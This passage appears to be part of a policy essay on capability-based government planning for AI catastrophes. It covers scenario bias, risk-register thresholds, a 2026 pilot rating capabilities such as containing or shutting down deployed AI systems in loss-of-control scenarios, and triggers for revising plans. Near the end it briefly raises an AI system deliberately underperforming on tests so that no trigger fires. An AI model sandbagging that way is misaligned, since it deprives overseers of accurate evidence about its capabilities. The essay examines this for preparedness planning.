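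Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, told the inquiry that it lacked the staff and money to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Senior scientists recommended general capabilities that a government could combine as needed, rather than a finished plan for every disease. Hallett wants both a range of scenarios and a set of core capabilities, which makes sense because officials need varied scenarios to find out which capabilities are general.

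### Twelve scenarios about terrorism

The US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios in the mid-2000s and used them to decide what its emergency services should be able to do. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 12 of the 15 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

The skew comes from counting how many scenarios each capability helps in. A capability that helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios but none of the other three is useful in 80% of the set, while one that helps only in those three is useful in 20%. If the set had five terrorism scenarios and ten others, the figures would be 33% and 67%, even though the capabilities would be the same. The scenarios also kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

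Scenarios about attacks can prepare a country for other emergencies. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity, that state and federal officials would clash, and that the response would need the public's help. All of this would matter in a natural epidemic too. But a set of scenarios skewed toward attacks neglects whatever only other emergencies need.

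Preparing for one disaster can also make another more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. They argue that such scenarios encourage governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which increases the risk of launching them by accident. Similarly, a government worried about fast cyberattacks might let an AI system strike back without human approval, which would make the government more vulnerable to faults in that system. The department should therefore test each response in scenarios it wasn't designed for.

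### Risks too unlikely for the register

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it should prepare for. The UK bases its public register on its National Security Risk Assessment. According to *Capability-Based Planning*, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. These limits may have changed, since the works cited for them date from 2018 and 2021 and the government produced a new edition in 2022.

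Such a floor is practical, because officials can't prepare for everything, and it is also low. A disaster that had exactly that likelihood and killed all 67 million people in the UK would add 670 expected deaths a year, fewer than occur on the country's roads. If officials could estimate likelihoods accurately, they would rarely exclude anything that mattered much to people alive today.

Whether extinction from AI gets onto the list depends almost entirely on whom officials ask. The forecasting tournament's estimates of the risk ran from about one in a million to 37%. Spread over the years to 2100, the highest estimate is about 600 times the minimum yearly likelihood for listing, and the lowest is less than a seven-hundredth of that minimum.

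The two-year limit may exclude more than the floor does. A government that needs five years to train specialists or build secure data centres has to start while the danger is still outside the limit. *Capability-Based Planning* also reports that the UK register lists AI as a chronic risk (a long-term pressure) rather than a possible sudden emergency.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment in 2021 and advised the government to set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness. Hallett agrees that likelihood should count for less. But ignoring likelihood is dangerous too. Montgomery and Nelson blame the "one percent doctrine", which treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, for excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. A sensible compromise would be to include severe risks in the register regardless of likelihood, and to consider likelihood when deciding how much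 to spend on each.

### A pilot that rates responses

*Capability-Based Planning* reports a 2026 pilot that avoids ranking risks by likelihood. A small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce collected scenarios for four threat classes and asked what a government would need to be able to do in each. For every class, the team chose three questions with two possible answers each, then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. If several fitted, it preferred the more severe ones.

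| Threat class | Questions that define the scenarios | Preparation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI improved itself? | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Is the outcome intended? Is the use authorised? Does a human approve the key action? | 57% |
| Biological attack or accident | Is the outcome intended? Is the use authorised? Do few or many have the AI? | 38% |
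| Cyberattack or cyber accident | Is the outcome intended? Do few or many have the AI? Does a human approve the key action? | 36% |

The team listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. The preparation gap in the table measures how often a scenario required a capability that a government couldn't improvise. It is largest for loss of control and concentration of power, where governments have the least experience.

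The team then compared five rules for prioritising capabilities. One counted every scenario in which a capability would help without severe side effects, and another counted only existential scenarios in which nothing could replace it. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that held up in a larger study, governments could start developing these two capabilities before agreeing on which risks worry them most.

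Some of this agreement is built in, because four of the five rules use the same minimum score for effectiveness. The fifth counts only measures that change the course of a crisis, and it ranks the measures differently. Containing AI systems already in use came top, passing in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in 4%. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but it doesn't remove the need for a way to shut AI systems down.

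Nine of the 13 capabilities the team rated were useful in at least one global catastrophe short of an existential one. The other four were all forms of containment (of computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure), and the team found that they were needed only in existential scenarios. This is encouraging, since a government that had prepared for lesser catastrophes would need only four more capabilities for the worst ones.

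But the team hadn't rated the severity of its cyber scenarios. Containing systems in use was decisive in about nine scenarios, while only seven counted as existential, so it probably helps in some cyberattacks too. That would make containment more worthwhile than the team's result suggests.

However, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that all 12 worked. A government could share most of its preparations across many crises and still fail in one of these scenarios for lack of a single capability.

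The team stresses that all these numbers are illustrative. It rated only a fifth of the capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and the raters were the same people who had chosen the scenarios. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team also preferred threats with a clear trigger or tangible harm, and its four classes include neither war between great powers nor the gradual loss of human influence. The pilot's method is promising, but its ranking is a hypothesis to test with many more raters.

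### Options that can change

Wright and Goodwin recommend checking three properties of each option. An option is flexible if the organisation can expand or shrink it later. It is diversified if it relies on a different technology, production base or group of customers from those the organisation already has. It is insurable if the organisation can insure against extreme losses.

They wrote mainly for companies, and no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction. A government could ask instead whether an option limits the worst loss. The security department might compare three options like this:

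| Option | Can it grow or shrink? | Does it rely on something different? | Does it limit the worst loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store one vaccine | Slowly | No, if hospitals already plan to use it | Only for one pathogen |
| Reserve a factory that can make many vaccines | Yes | Yes, if it has its own suppliers | Only if the epidemic is slow enough |
| Train engineers to run the power grid by hand | Yes | Yes, it works without AI | Yes, for many kinds of AI failure |

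The factory is more flexible than the stockpile but takes longer to help. If it takes 100 days to produce a new vaccine, the department also needs a way to slow the epidemic for those 100 days. Flexible options are therefore weakest in the fast catastrophes that AI might cause, and the department may also need less flexible ones that are ready immediately.

### Signs that it is time to change the plan

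In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise governments to plan for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, whether or not experts agree on their probability. Defence planners already do this for a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

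The British experience suggests, however, that a hard scenario leads to useful tools only if planners look for ways to change the outcome. The British scenario, with 820,000 deaths, was demanding, but planners didn't build a tracing system, because they assumed that the disease would spread whatever they did.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers for reassessment, observable signs that a plan's assumptions no longer hold. Two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans based on slow progress need revising.

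Such a sign can come quickly. At the pace METR estimates, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow from 12 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about eight months. If a backup control system for the power grid takes two years to build, the department can't wait for this trigger before starting. It could use the trigger for quicker steps, such as limiting what AI systems on the grid can do.

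The right trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the job market, although governments need years to set up the programmes.

They warn against trip wires that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, but policy did not change dramatically, and people argue about what each milestone means. But officials who are free to decide what a trigger means can also ignore it. The department could instead commit to a 30-day deadline after any trigger, by which ministers would have to change the plan or publish their reasons for keeping it.

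Someone also has to notice the sign. AI companies can best measure how much of their research is done by AI, but Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to share the figures, partly because of competition. An AI system that deliberately did badly in tests might not set off a trigger. The department therefore has good reason to start its slowest preparations, and those against irreversible harm, without waiting for a sign.
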